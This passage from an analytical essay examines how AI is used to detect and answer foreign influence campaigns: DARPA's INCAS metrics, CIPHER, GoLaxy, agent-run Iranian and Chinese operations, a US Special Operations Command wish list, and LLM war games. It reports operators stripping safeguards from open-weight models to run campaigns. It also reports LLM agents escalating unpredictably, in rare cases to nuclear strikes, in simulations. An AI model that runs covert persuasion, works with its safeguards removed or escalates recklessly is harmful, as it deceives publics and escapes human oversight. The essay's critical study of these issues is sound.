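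Goldfarb and Lindsay expect few military problems to allow such rules. Information in war is unreliable, and if software learns to solve a problem well, a clever enemy will change the problem by using tactics absent from the training examples or by poisoning the data. The judgements are also controversial because they involve political preferences and moral values on which allies, ministers and officers disagree. The table gives the four combinations they distinguish, with their example of each and one from the air base.

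| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | Machines have the advantage: logistics; translating posts about the lease | Automation is risky: errors in targeting; reporting accounts as hostile on thin evidence |
| Difficult judgement | People and machines work together: intelligence and planning; mapping who repeats the leak story | People have the advantage: strategy and command; deciding whether to answer the leak story |

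Influence campaigns fit this theory well because analysts have plenty of posts but few of the facts needed to interpret them. RIO's developers had few confirmed campaign accounts to train it on, and French investigators can measure an operation's visibility but not its effect on votes. The rival also controls much of the evidence.

Part of the argument is true by definition, however. If judgement means setting the payoffs, no amount of prediction can count as judgement. A critic could answer that a model trained on a minister's past decisions might predict which payoffs she would choose. That could work for decisions she makes every week, which are close to the exception for rules stated in advance, but she may vote on a base lease only once. The essay also predates today's LLMs, which will readily write a memo ranking the options. Any such ranking still depends on how the outcomes are weighted.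 If the minister did not supply the weights, they came from whoever trained the model or wrote the prompt, perhaps without thinking about them.

The rest is a forecast, which Goldfarb and Lindsay base on economic reasoning and military history, not on tests of units that use AI. They argued for it again in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), published in the journal *International Security*, where it still has defenders. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2026), Brenner expects AI to improve strategic planning and short-term political forecasts. He does not think governments can rely on it for judgement, and he doubts they will have adequate data, because of secrecy, legal limits and deliberate spoofing.

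Some people in the armed forces reached a similar position early. In *Next Generation Intelligence Integration*, a paper for the Marine Corps staff college, Gorman (2019) wanted human judgement to remain "paramount" and warned that over-reliance on technology can give people a false sense of security. Yet he ranked rejecting AI, or adopting it too timidly, as the greatest risk. Supporters of this view can want extensive automation as long as people still make the decisions.

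### INCAS

DARPA followed this view when it built its Influence Campaign Awareness and Sensemaking programme (INCAS), which supplied Elmas and colleagues' data on the Israel-Hamas war. The programme started in August 2021 with a planned budget of $59.5 million over four years, according to The Washington Times (2021). Brian Kettler, who ran it, told prospective contractors in a briefing, *INfluence Campaign Awareness & Sensemaking (INCAS)* (Kettler, 2020), that its focus was "on sensemaking, not countering influence operations".

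Kettler complained that analysts did nearly everything by hand. They wrote keyword queries, read hundreds or thousands of documents, and stated their confidence in the result based on their own experience. A new campaign could stay too small to appear in any list of trending topics, and nobody yet knew which hashtags to search for.

His main illustration was a blog attacking an American base in "Country X", a case much like the invented one. INCAS tools would look for three kinds of indicator. The agenda is what the author wants readers to believe or do, which here is to believe that the United States is poisoning the country and should clean up and pay reparations. Concerns are divisive issues and deeply held values, such as pollution, crime and sovereignty. Emotions are strong feelings such as outrage. The contractors also had to propose further indicators. None of the three core indicators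 shows that a text is false or that a foreign state is behind it, since a post by a resident furious about the polluted stream would contain all three.

Two papers describe how software can find concerns in posts. In *Large Language Models Reveal Information Operation Goals, Tactics, and Narrative Frames* (2024), experts first list the concerns that matter in a particular country, and an LLM then labels posts with them. *From Stance to Concern* (2022) also considers the moral values that a post appeals to. It suggests that a single actor may be behind several seemingly separate accounts if they invoke the same values and concerns. However, members of one church might match each other just as closely without a single actor behind their accounts.

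DARPA (2021) divided the work into five technical areas and gave the search for indicators to three teams, led by Smart Information Flow Technologies, Protagonist Technology and the University of Southern California (USC). Teams from USC and the University of Illinois were to group audience members by how they reacted to messages, instead of by fixed categories such as age, and then estimate each group's demographic attributes and its "psychographic" ones, meaning its worldviews, morals and values.

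DARPA hypothesized that psychographic attributes would be useful. Kettler cited a marketing study in which adverts matched to personality raised clicks by 40% and purchases by 50%, but the study's examples were beauty products and game apps. Buying a different lipstick is a much smaller change than turning against a military alliance.

Both sets of results feed a campaign model, which Uncharted Software was responsible for. The model is a structured record that links messages, audience reactions, suspected actors, aims and events over time, with the evidence for each link. An analyst looking into the air base might connect the leak story to the imitation newspaper, note which groups responded with outrage, and mark the link to the residents' association as doubtful. Lockheed Martin was to supply the data and the testbed, and a University of Maryland laboratory was to run the evaluations.

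In *Influence Campaign Awareness and Sensemaking (INCAS) Frequently Asked Questions* (2020), DARPA told bidders how far the automation should go. Analysts would organise the indicators and settle any conflicts between the tools' results, and attribution would not be fully automated. When one bidder asked whether the tools might place an advert on social media to provoke a revealing reaction, DARPA ruled out any active engagement with the target population. It also excluded simulations and "what if" questions, so the tools would not estimate what might happen if the embassy replied.

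These limits applied to the research, but the agencies that received the tools would have been free to do more. Kettler told The Washington Times that agencies could use them to help spread American narratives and to stop content from going viral, and that DARPA would not decide how the government used them. The Illinois researchers called their part a first step towards effective countermeasures. A messaging unit would want a list of the groups near the base that react with outrage, and of the values that explain their outrage. Some critics say INCAS serves censorship, and a promise to build only sensemaking tools can't fully resolve their objection, because it doesn't bind the tools' users.

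### What counted as success

Kettler set targets for each phase. The first two phases were to last 18 months each, and the third was to last 12 months and include an operational partner.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting influence messages (F-score) | above 0.8 | above 0.9 | above 0.9 |
| Extracting agenda, concerns, emotions and other indicators (average F-score) | above 0.7 | above 0.8 | above 0.8 |
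| Demographic attributes (F-score) | above 0.85 | above 0.9 | above 0.9 |
| Psychographic attributes (average F-score) | above 0.7 | above 0.75 | above 0.8 |
| Gain in analysts' sensemaking (Cohen's *d*) | at least 0.5 on two or more measures | at least 0.8 on three or more | at least 0.8 on all |

The F-score, also called F1, combines precision and recall:

$$F = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

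A tool with 90% precision and 72% recall has an F1 score of 0.8, and so does a tool with 72% precision and 90% recall. The first wrongly flags fewer innocent messages, while the second misses fewer hostile ones. Which is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Goldfarb and Lindsay reserve that kind of judgment for people, but setting a target that treats the two tools as equal settles it in advance.

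The base rate matters here, as it did for RIO. If a tool reaches 90% precision and 90% recall when half the messages belong to campaigns, its F-score will fall to about 0.15 in traffic where only 1% do.

Cohen's *d* measures whether the tools help the people who use them. It is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the pooled standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary within the groups:

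$$d = \frac{\text{mean with tools} - \text{mean without tools}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

Suppose analysts without the tools average 60 points on a test of how well they understand a campaign, with a standard deviation of 10. A *d* of 0.5, conventionally a medium effect, means that analysts with the tools average 65. A *d* of 0.8, conventionally a large effect, means that they average 68. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen analyst with the tools would outscore a randomly chosen analyst without them about 64% of the time in the first case and 71% in the second. Even with the large effect, the analyst without the tools would score higher about 29% of the time.

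Kettler planned to give two groups of analysts, or student analysts, the same fixed time to study a scenario, one group with the tools and one without. This is the right comparison, because a classifier with an excellent F-score doesn't help analysts who misread its output. But an experiment needs about 64 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true *d* of 0.5. In the early phases, the tools also had to reach the target on only two or three measures, which is easier to do by luck if the evaluators try many. The sensemaking scores were to come from questionnaires, which would need questions with known answers to test whether analysts understood the campaign better. Asking analysts how well they felt they understood it would mostly measure whether they liked the software.

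DARPA's page on the programme, *INCAS*, lists it as complete and gives no results. Neither scores against the targets nor the names of any agencies that adopted the tools appear to be public. DARPA had expected the tools to be useful across the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and the rest of the government, but had not chosen users when the work began. Other DARPA-funded work in this area is also hard for outsiders to check. *Clustering Document Parts* (2024) presents a method for detecting campaigns in collections of documents, but DARPA's restrictions kept the team from releasing its data, and the team had not shown that the method works on an entirely new dataset.

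### CIPHER and other tools

More is known about one analyst's experience with CIPHER, a Canadian tool. Brian McQuinn of the University of Regina and Matthew Taylor of the University of Alberta developed it with a grant from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. According to the University of Maryland's *New grant with Cody Buntain*, they meant it for civil society groups that lacked the expertise to build such a tool. Calgary Journal's *Canadian researchers develop AI tool to fight online disinformation* (2026) explains that CIPHER scans foreign media sites for dubious claims, which a human fact-checker then assesses. At the time, it analysed only Russian campaigns, with Chinese-language ones to follow.

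The tester was Marcus Kolga, who runs the Canadian monitoring platform DisinfoWatch and has reported on foreign interference for 20 years. He told The Kyiv Independent, in *Canadian AI software could flip Russia's disinformation war on Europe*, that an analysis that usually took him half a day to a day now took a few hours, and that the tool was "scarily accurate". Kolga still uses it, which is some evidence that it helps. But he had worked with McQuinn on a report in 2023, and one experienced user's estimate of his own time is much weaker evidence than a comparison between two groups. The article gives no precision or recall, so readers can't tell how many claims the tool missed or wrongly flagged.

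McQuinn, Taylor and Cody Buntain of the University of Maryland turned the project into a company in October 2025. In BetaKit's *Meet the AI company tracking the foreign actors stoking Alberta separatism*, McQuinn said they were in an arms race with malicious actors targeting Canada. Separatism has many sincere supporters in Alberta, so the company's analysts face the residents' association problem on a large scale. In the University of Regina's *AI disinformation deepfakes and the fight to protect what is real* (2026), McQuinn says that ordinary Canadians pass on 83% of the disinformation in his team's research. Finding a false claim therefore does little to identify a foreign operative.

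WatchOwl, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, shows how easily a sensemaking tool can acquire other functions. In *Machine Intelligence to Detect, Characterise, and Defend against Influence Operations*, Volkova describes how the system detects misleading content on Twitter, measures how fast and how evenly it spreads, identifies vulnerable groups and separates the reactions of bots from those of people. Her team also used machine translation and text generation for what they call real-time defence. The same software could then be used both to identify people vulnerable to a story and to help write messages for them.

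In France, VIGINUM identifies campaigns and the foreign ministry runs the reply, a division that holds however much of the detection VIGINUM automates. McQuinn hopes to pilot CIPHER in the Baltic countries and later in Ukraine.

### Too slow, and already framed

An obvious objection is that people take too long to decide. The forged memo about nuclear weapons could circulate throughout the host country in an evening, while the embassy waits for a lawyer to review its reply. Goldfarb and Lindsay lend this objection some further support. They expect that as AI spreads through an organisation, more people will take part in each judgement and be able to block it, and they warn of second-guessing and "decision paralysis".

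Defenders of this view can point out that reading is often the slow part of the work, and that this is where Kolga saved his hours. The lease vote is a year away, and a hasty reply may draw attention to a memo that few people have seen. For foreseeable cases, officials can decide in advance. McQuinn wants CIPHER to predict which stories Russian outlets will tell about a coming event, so that analysts can warn audiences beforehand. These answers are convincing for most of the year before the vote, but much weaker for the last two days, when a new forgery may appear that no prepared statement fits. Anyone who still insists on a human decision at that point has to accept that some replies will come too late, and argue that this does less harm than letting a machine accuse the wrong people.

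A harder objection to answer is that the machine has already shaped the decision by the time the analyst sees anything. INCAS analysts would start from messages that software had selected, under headings that its designers had chosen. Kettler also wanted the tools to learn from the analyst's campaign model, and the data feed to favour messages relevant to it. If an analyst tentatively adds the residents' association to the model, the software may bring up more posts that seem to connect it to the rival, and the guess will start to look like a finding. This can happen even to an analyst who checks every item carefully, so it differs from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

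Supporters of the tools can reply that analysts never had an unfiltered view. Without such tools, analysts depend on their own keywords and the platforms' lists of trending topics, and DARPA attributed some of the weakness of existing practice to confirmation bias. A campaign model at least keeps the evidence where a colleague can challenge it, and Uncharted's tools were meant to let analysts compare rival models of the same events. This is a fair defence of the software against the old methods, but it doesn't show that analysts notice what the software leaves out. DARPA's planned comparison could have tested this by including a campaign that the tools were known to miss and counting how many analysts in each group found it.

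## The view that machines should answer campaigns within aims set by people

Supporters of automated response start from the hardest case for the cautious view, a new forgery that spreads in the last days before a vote. They want people to set the aims and limits in advance and software to do the rest. In the air base case, the minister would set the aim of keeping the lease without damaging relations with the country's ally. The commander might forbid false statements and any message to the residents' association. Software agents would then decide which residents to address, when, and in what words. This view therefore gives machines operational decisions about audience and timing, which go well beyond drafting.

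### Speed, scale and personalisation

Suppose an agent runs each of the rival's 400 accounts and writes to 20 residents a day, for a total of 8,000 personal messages. An officer who needs ten minutes to write a suitable answer can write 48 in an eight-hour day. Answering every message would take about 167 officers who know the local language and disputes, which is more than any embassy has.

Telley (2018), a US Army information operations officer, made this argument in *The Influence Machine* before LLMs were in wide use. He imagined a machine that would write its own content, use personal data to pick the people most likely to accept it, and distribute it without pause. He compared the roughly 300 tweets a day from The New York Times with the 25,000 a day he attributed to the Internet Research Agency. He had little faith in rebuttal, because British Army studies had found that responses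 to misinformation took hours or days, and because he believed that debunking a lie helps it spread.

Telley also claimed that influence grows exponentially while drones and other weapons do not, because people pass messages on. This is only sometimes true. Suppose *N* people see a post at first, and each of them leads *r* others to see it on average. If *r* is below 1, the spread dies out and the total audience is

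$$N(1 + r + r^2 + \dots) = \frac{N}{1-r}$$

With 1,000 first readers and *r* at 0.5, the total is 2,000. A machine that publishes ten times as many such posts gets at most ten times the audience, which helps the operator but isn't exponential growth. If *r* is above 1, the audience multiplies until the story runs out of new people. At 1.5 per hour, the twelfth hour brings about 130 times as many new readers as the start, so an embassy that waits half a day for its lawyer has missed its best chance to respond. Speed therefore matters a great deal for the rare story that takes off and very little for the rest. Supporters can fairly reply that nobody knows in the first hour which kind of story the memo is.

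The other half of the case is personalisation. In *Channeling Augustus*, Yayboke argues that a message's audience and timing matter as much as its content. He describes a chain of AI agents. The first agents map the important websites and accounts in a foreign country, and people check the list. Others collect and filter posts from those sources, summarise them for commanders, and suggest where and when to publish. Agents can also write the messages. Yayboke is a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and chief operating officer of FilterLabs.AI, a firm in this business. He argues for American offensive operations, so his case doesn't depend on there being a hostile campaign to answer.

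### GoLaxy and the campaigns run by agents

The threat that supporters cite most often is GoLaxy, a Chinese system that began as software for playing the board game Go. The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* summarises two New York Times articles about it, including an essay by Brett Benson, a political scientist, and Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official. According to these articles, GoLaxy scans public social media, tailors messages to particular readers, and can quickly draft posts that support the Chinese government and counter its opponents. Materials behind the reporting indicate that it has run campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan and collected data on members of Congress. Some of this rests on the company's private claims about what it can do, and companies that sell persuasion have reason to exaggerate. The articles show that GoLaxy aims to influence opinion and has taken some steps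 to do so, but they do not show that it has changed anyone's mind.

Stronger evidence of automation came on 18 September 2026, when The New York Times reported that Iran and China had used AI agents to run campaigns, according to Anews' *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026). The agents set up fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with political posts and coordinated their messages. US officials and researchers called these some of the first known cases in which agents based on Chinese models did nearly all the work of a campaign. They also considered the campaigns fairly crude.

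The models were open-weight, so anyone could download and alter them. Ynet, an Israeli news site, reports that the operators removed the safeguards and ran the models on their own machines, where no AI company could cut off their access. This suits a country like Iran, whose own AI programme is short of money and technology because of sanctions, according to Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict*.

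It is less certain how autonomous the Iranian campaign was. Its accounts, which posed as ordinary Americans in big cities and criticised the Republican Party, had nearly 80,000 followers. Three weeks earlier, Meta had announced that it had removed what is almost certainly the same network. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) puts it at 35 accounts with about 79,400 followers, and describes operators who used AI to make some of the content, but doesn't mention agents. The operators also wrote to politicians and news outlets to propose collaborations, and none accepted. Meta judged the reach "moderate". The claim of near-complete automation comes from the officials and researchers in the Times report, while Meta's description is compatible with people running the accounts themselves and using an image generator.

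It is also unclear whether automation has led to a flood of posts. Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication less slop* reports that Russian and Chinese fake accounts halved their posting between 2024 and 2026. The number active on X stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country. The company, a contractor, concludes that the operators are probably using AI to write better posts rather than more posts, and that few use agents to create accounts. It can only count the accounts it recognises, so its figures would miss well-disguised agents. Still, a defence built to match an opponent's volume may address the wrong problem.

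The American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 looked like the obvious next target. In *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, Drozdiak (2026) reported in October that foreign operators had used ChatGPT and Claude to plan large campaigns abroad, but that it was unclear whether they were doing so for the midterms. Her sources considered Russia the most aggressive of the three. Days before the vote, Okaz's *انتخابات التجديد النصفي الأمريكية.. ترمب يلوّح بـ«الفيتو» ومخاوف من تأثير خارجي* (2026) relayed a CNN report that Russia was spreading falsehoods about Democratic candidates and that China was targeting local candidates it saw as hostile. Iran, whose agents had alarmed officials in September, had been relatively quiet.

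In 2024, US intelligence officials told reporters that AI had accelerated foreign influence operations but not revolutionised them (The Washington Times, 2024). The 2026 campaigns weaken that judgement about how operators work, but much less about the results they achieve.

### The Special Operations Command's list

The most explicit official request for automated replies came from US Special Operations Command. In August 2025 The Intercept disclosed a list of technologies the command hoped to acquire within five to seven years. For its military information support operations (MISO), it wanted agentic systems, or teams of LLMs with specialised roles, to influence audiences at greater scale. The command said the online world moves too fast for its staff to engage an audience adequately.

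The software would scrape the information environment, analyse the situation and reply in line with MISO objectives. It would respond to posts, "suppress dissenting arguments" and produce source material that others could cite to support friendly messages. It would also access the "profiles, networks, and systems" of people who try to counter or discredit the command's messages, and use what it found to tailor more persuasive messages to each of them. Taken literally, accessing "systems" could include breaking into their computers.

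The command also wanted to rehearse campaigns in simulation. AI agents would imitate the members of a planning team, devise campaigns and test them on simulated individuals and groups, and eventually on models of whole societies. It is an open question whether such models would behave like any real public.

This goes well beyond the argument from speed, which supports, at most, quick answers to hostile campaigns. "Dissenting arguments" covers anyone who disagrees. The instruction about critics would fit the residents' association near the air base better than it fits the rival's 400 accounts, because the association is trying to discredit the embassy's messages and has real members with profiles to study.

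Dan Lessard, a spokesman for the command, told The Intercept that the Pentagon's framework for responsible AI requires "human oversight and decision-making", and that the operations don't target the American public. He didn't specify which decisions, so his statement is compatible with a person approving each reply or only the programme. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual requires a commander to approve each series of messages, but a system that writes a new reply for every reader in real time could hardly wait for that. Somebody would have to approve whole types of message in advance, or most messages would go out unapproved.

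The list records what the command wanted and is not evidence of a purchase. The command's interest dates back to at least 2020, when General Richard Clarke, then its commander, said the military would need AI and machine learning to influence populations.

### Which decisions people would keep

William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon, told The Intercept that China and Russia are running AI-enabled campaigns at scale and that "countering those campaigns likely requires AI at-scale responses". Krohley (2025), in *Anchoring Intelligence*, wants the US military's AI agents to identify synthetic content, take down bot networks and generate counter-messages at machine speed. But he also argues that AI agents are corrupting the online data that military software depends on, so people on the ground must supply an independent picture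 of what a population thinks.

His second point is a problem for his first, because an agent that responds to the mood near the air base has to measure that mood, and much of the outrage it reads may come from the rival's agents. The agent could then spend a week trying to persuade accounts that no person reads.

The Joint Special Operations University, which teaches American special forces, published *Artificial Intelligence and Military Information Support Operations in Strategic Competition* (2025). According to the university's summary, the paper recommends adding real-time sentiment analysis and "deepfake counter-messaging" to doctrine and strategy. That phrase could mean responding to deepfakes or using deepfakes to respond, and authorising one is very different from authorising the other.

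| | Work for machines | Decisions left to people |
|---|---|---|
| Telley | Sort combat footage, write releases from military data, answer reporters, run a few accounts | An authority outside the military coordinates and supervises; people withhold details that would endanger a mission |
| Special Operations Command | Collect, analyse, reply, tailor messages to critics, rehearse | MISO objectives; further "decision-making" that the command has not specified |
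| Marcellino | "Responses" at scale, which need not be messages | None specified |
| Yayboke | Find sources, analyse them, suggest audience and timing, write content | Checking the sources; "multiple points of control", not listed; no domestic use, and no content that encourages harm to civilians |
| Krohley | Detect fakes, take down bot networks, write counter-messages | Observing and interpreting local conditions; no approval step specified |
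| Joint Special Operations University paper | Sentiment analysis, deepfake counter-messaging | None specified in the university's summary |

Nobody in the table proposes that machines should choose the aims, but they agree on little else. Yayboke is close to the cautious view when his agents only suggest a time and an audience, but departs from it when they write and deploy the messages. Telley wants truthful content, which is a real limit, but he would also accept messages that are sometimes unattributed, so a reader could receive accurate facts without knowing who sent them.

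The limits are also harder to apply than to state. A commander can forbid messages to the residents' association, but the agent must then recognise its members among thousands of accounts that share the same links, which coordination detection does poorly. A ban on false statements requires checking each statement before it goes out. Supporters of automated reply must believe that Goldfarb and Lindsay's exception for rules stated in advance covers most of the conversation about a polluted stream.

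### Does an automated campaign need an automated reply?

An automated attack may well require some automation in the defence, but it doesn't follow, as Marcellino infers, that a machine should talk to the public. When spammers automated email, providers responded with automated filters rather than by writing to the spammers' victims.

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) offers the best evidence on removal. Meta identified generative AI in every influence network it describes, in some cases in automated systems that needed little human work for each post. It still found these networks through behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts, which AI doesn't easily hide. Two of the networks had very different followings, and AI can't explain the difference because both used it. A Russian network invented people with videos, biographies and research articles, and spent about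 $6,400 on adverts, but its 24 accounts and pages had roughly 200 followers each on Facebook and Instagram. A network based in France and Spain had 38 accounts and pages, and about 184,200 accounts followed its pages. It first built an audience with patriotic adverts that avoided politics, then slipped political posts into people's feeds.

Removal has its own weaknesses. Meta can't count the networks it missed, and the Iranian one gained followers for several months before Meta removed it. Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign, stopped on Meta's platforms in late January 2026 and came back in March to attack the Hungarian opposition. Meta removed that activity before the election, and in May the operators resumed targeting France and Germany. But a government that answered Doppelganger with messages would also have to respond each time the campaign returned, and the fake accounts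 would stay in place.

AI companies can also cut operators off. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a ban on accounts, probably Chinese, that used ChatGPT to pose as Americans and campaign against new data centres. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists state propaganda institutions among those that misused its models. Companies can't cut off operators who use open-weight models, but those operators still need accounts on somebody's platform. According to Ynet, a Meta spokesman said the company's automated systems removed most of the accounts in a separate Israeli case involving agents and a Chinese model.

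Exposure is slower because it needs attribution, which may take longer than the campaign. Telley's complaint that exposure spreads the lie is strongest against a point-by-point rebuttal, which has to repeat the claim. An embassy can show who registered the imitation newspaper without repeating what the memo said, and the finding stays useful for every later story from the same source. Governments that answer covertly can also be exposed themselves. In 2022 researchers revealed a network of fake accounts that US Central Command had run against Russia and Iran. The network had attracted few readers, and its discovery embarrassed the Pentagon. A covert reply system with thousands of accounts would give investigators far more to find.

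Advance warning avoids the problem of speed because it comes before the campaign's message. GZERO Media's *How US adversaries are messing with the election* describes how American intelligence officials briefed reporters on Russian, Iranian and Chinese efforts in September 2024 and published a one-page summary. A warning can be general ("expect forged documents about the base before the vote") and still help someone who later sees a forgery. It is also inexpensive, and people receive it under the government's name.

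By 2026 the United States had let this capacity decline. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (2026) says that the Trump administration scaled back its efforts against foreign disinformation in elections. DiMolfetta's *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (2026) reports weaker cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners. Okaz, citing CNN, adds that technical problems disrupted a classified briefing for election officials in October, and that local officials' distrust of the administration made the gap worse. In September, however, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the whole defence intelligence system to prioritise election security, according to UA.News' *Pentagon receives intelligence to protect the facility from foreign supplies* (2026), which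 relays Fox News and finds it unclear what the order changed. Faster counter-messages would not have fixed these problems, because officials who knew of a campaign lacked a reliable way to tell the people running the elections, some of whom distrusted them.

In a 2020 experiment, Clayton and colleagues found that general warnings reduce belief in false headlines. The choice between removal, exposure, warning and automated reply also depends on what happens when each goes wrong. A mistaken removal silences a real user, who can appeal. A mistaken exposure is worse because it publicly accuses innocent people. A mistaken warning makes people suspicious of something harmless. If automated replies are wrong for their audience, thousands of an ally's citizens receive personal messages arguing with them before anyone notices. The agents that write the replies can also make factual errors or fall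 under an attacker's control.

A narrower kind of automated answer avoids much of this. Meta supports Sago, a chatbot run by the company Mythos Labs. People in Southeast Asia can forward it a suspicious message or job offer, and it assesses whether the message is likely to be a scam and explains the risks, in more than 40 languages. When people search for recruitment material from a Nigerian fraud network, Meta also directs them to a chatbot that tries to educate them. Both tools deal with fraud rather than foreign propaganda, and Meta gives no figures to support its belief that a conversation changes behaviour more than a static page does.

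Something similar could work near the air base. A resident forwards the memo to a service that openly belongs to the embassy, and learns within seconds that it is a forgery and how investigators know. The resident decides whether and when to ask, so the software chooses only the wording. The service can answer any number of questions at any hour without profiling anyone. However, it reaches only people who already have doubts, since those who believed the memo at once will not write in.

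## The view that machines should help choose the aims

Supporters of automated replies would still have the minister decide whether the air base is worth keeping. Bolder proposals would also use software to help make that decision.

A machine could propose aims for people to choose from. For example, an LLM might suggest seeking a shorter lease on the base, which the minister would accept or reject. A machine could also revise the aims as events unfold. After a bad week in the polls, it might switch from seeking full renewal to seeking a shorter lease, and the minister would find out later. In the most extreme version, the machine would set the aims unaided and decide whether the country should want the base at all.

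Most of the published support is for letting machines propose, and much of it concerns plans rather than aims. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025), of Tampere University in Finland, asked Microsoft's Copilot about military uses of LLMs and then judged its answers. One answer was that LLMs could help people make strategic decisions by analysing or simulating large amounts of data. The researchers see some value in this if people stay in charge, but they also point to invented facts, poor reasoning and answers that changed from one day to the next. In China, Pu, Tang and colleagues, in *Research on Multi-Agent Construction for Strategic Intelligence Based on Large Language Models*, describe a team of LLM agents that handles an intelligence request from start to decision support. They report that it shows better strategic judgement than a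 simple LLM but is weak at deep analysis and at understanding complex requests. Both kinds of system start from a question that somebody else has asked. The US Special Operations Command wants to rehearse campaigns on models of whole societies, but this too takes the objectives as given.

Hardly anyone seems to defend letting a system revise the aims by itself. The argument for it would presumably be that aims become outdated. If the public debate moves from the lease to compensation for the polluted stream, an agent that keeps pressing for full renewal could do harm every day until the minister's next meeting. But the minister could make the choice herself in advance, for example by telling the embassy to switch to a shorter lease if support falls below 30%, so that the machine would only have to read a poll.

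Nobody prominent seems to argue that machines should set a country's aims on their own. James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, raises the possibility in an essay for CSIS, but only as an imagined future in which rival AIs define their own objectives and people suffer the consequences.

### Why a minister might want the help

The case for letting machines propose aims rests mainly on how badly people choose them. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that leaders tend to see rival governments as more united and calculating than they are, and to assume that their own good intentions are obvious. A minister who makes the second mistake will think that somebody must have misled the angry residents near the base.

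Leaders also stick with failing aims. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw had business students divide research money between two parts of a company. Students who had picked one part themselves and then learned that it had done badly gave it the most money in the next round. A minister who has publicly promised that the base will stay is in much the same position.

An LLM made no such promise and can produce 50 possible aims in a minute, although many may be poor or near-duplicates. It could also show where aims conflict. The figures in the table below are invented. *R* is the chance that parliament renews the lease in some form, and *F* is the share of the host country's public that will think well of the ally a year later.

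| Possible aim | *R* | *F* |
|---|---|---|
| Full renewal, whatever the cost to relations | 70% | 40% |
| Full renewal, with a public commitment to clean up the stream | 65% | 55% |
| A shorter lease | 60% | 65% |
| Full renewal, with local opponents discredited | 55% | 35% |

The last aim is worse than each of the others on both measures, so the minister can drop it without deciding which measure matters more. The other three involve a trade-off. If *w* is the weight she gives to renewal, from 0 to 1, the value of an aim is

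$$V = wR + (1-w)F$$

With these numbers, the shorter lease is best when *w* is below about 0.67, renewal at any cost is best above 0.75, and renewal with a clean-up is best only in the narrow range between. This could help a minister who has told one audience that the base comes first and another that friendship does, because it shows her how much the best choice depends on which she meant.

However, the calculation is only as good as *R* and *F*. *F* is a proxy for good relations, and both are forecasts of foreigners' responses. The case therefore depends on evidence that LLMs give sound strategic advice and can predict how foreign audiences will react.

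### Huanyu Zhiying 1.0

In April 2026, Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou unveiled Huanyu Zhiying 1.0, a system that combines prediction with advice on what to say. According to *China Is Building an AI System for Tailoring Its Foreign Propaganda*, Homeland Security Newswire's repost of an Australian Strategic Policy Institute article, the system contains more than 10,000 simulated users from a claimed 18 countries. It models how they and their media might respond to an event or a message, and its developers want it to help formulate China's response.

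The developers say they built the users from three kinds of data. One is the university's survey, *The World Looks at China*, which polled people in Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada, India, Malaysia, France and South Africa. The other two are the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of social and political attitudes, and public posts on social media. A profile might represent a middle-class progressive man in Australia or a working-class conservative woman in Malaysia.

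The developers have not named the 18 countries or said which data they used for each. Since the university's survey covered eight countries, at least ten of the populations must be based on the other two sources. The posts are especially risky as a source of opinions about China, because some will come from China's own fake accounts. A system that learns from them could overestimate how favourably foreigners view China.

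Huanyu Zhiying tests messages against a model's predictions about people. Homeland Security Newswire compares it to a wind tunnel, but a wind tunnel tests a prototype in real air, with the forces it will meet in use. There appear to be no public figures on how often the model's predictions are right.

The published material describes a system that refines messages, and does not suggest that software picks China's political aims. The software could still affect them. Suppose officials want Australians to support China's position on Taiwan, but every version of that message fails with the simulated Australians, while messages that cast doubt on the American alliance do well. The officials may decide to undermine support for the alliance instead. The software would then have changed their aim, even though it only rated messages, because its ratings affected which aim looked achievable.

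Other Chinese organisations describe similar tools. The company Zhongke Wenge, which says it serves the Central Propaganda Department, sells "assisted decision-making" tools for gauging how stories are received at home and abroad, according to the China Media Project. Measuring reactions to a published story in this way is a better check than simulating an audience. Qu Yingpu, the editor-in-chief of the state newspaper China Daily, wrote that AI is changing from a "cognitive tool" for understanding foreign audiences into an "action tool" for reaching them, according to Lingua Sinica's *The Propaganda Promise of AI* (2026). His examples include AI agents and a synthetic presenter. None of them chooses an aim, and the Communist Party's leadership made external propaganda a priority.

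### Language models in war games

Most of the evidence on LLMs as strategists comes from war games, in which players act as governments in an invented crisis. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first large tests. In each game, one LLM played eight agents, each governing a fictional country over 14 turns. Every turn, an agent could choose up to three of 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and send messages. Some games started from peace, others from an invasion or a cyberattack. The team tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and a version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm.

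All five models escalated in some form, often in sudden jumps that were hard to predict. Most did so even when the game began without a conflict. The agents tended to build up arms against one another, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. These models are now obsolete, so the results matter mostly because they prompted later tests.

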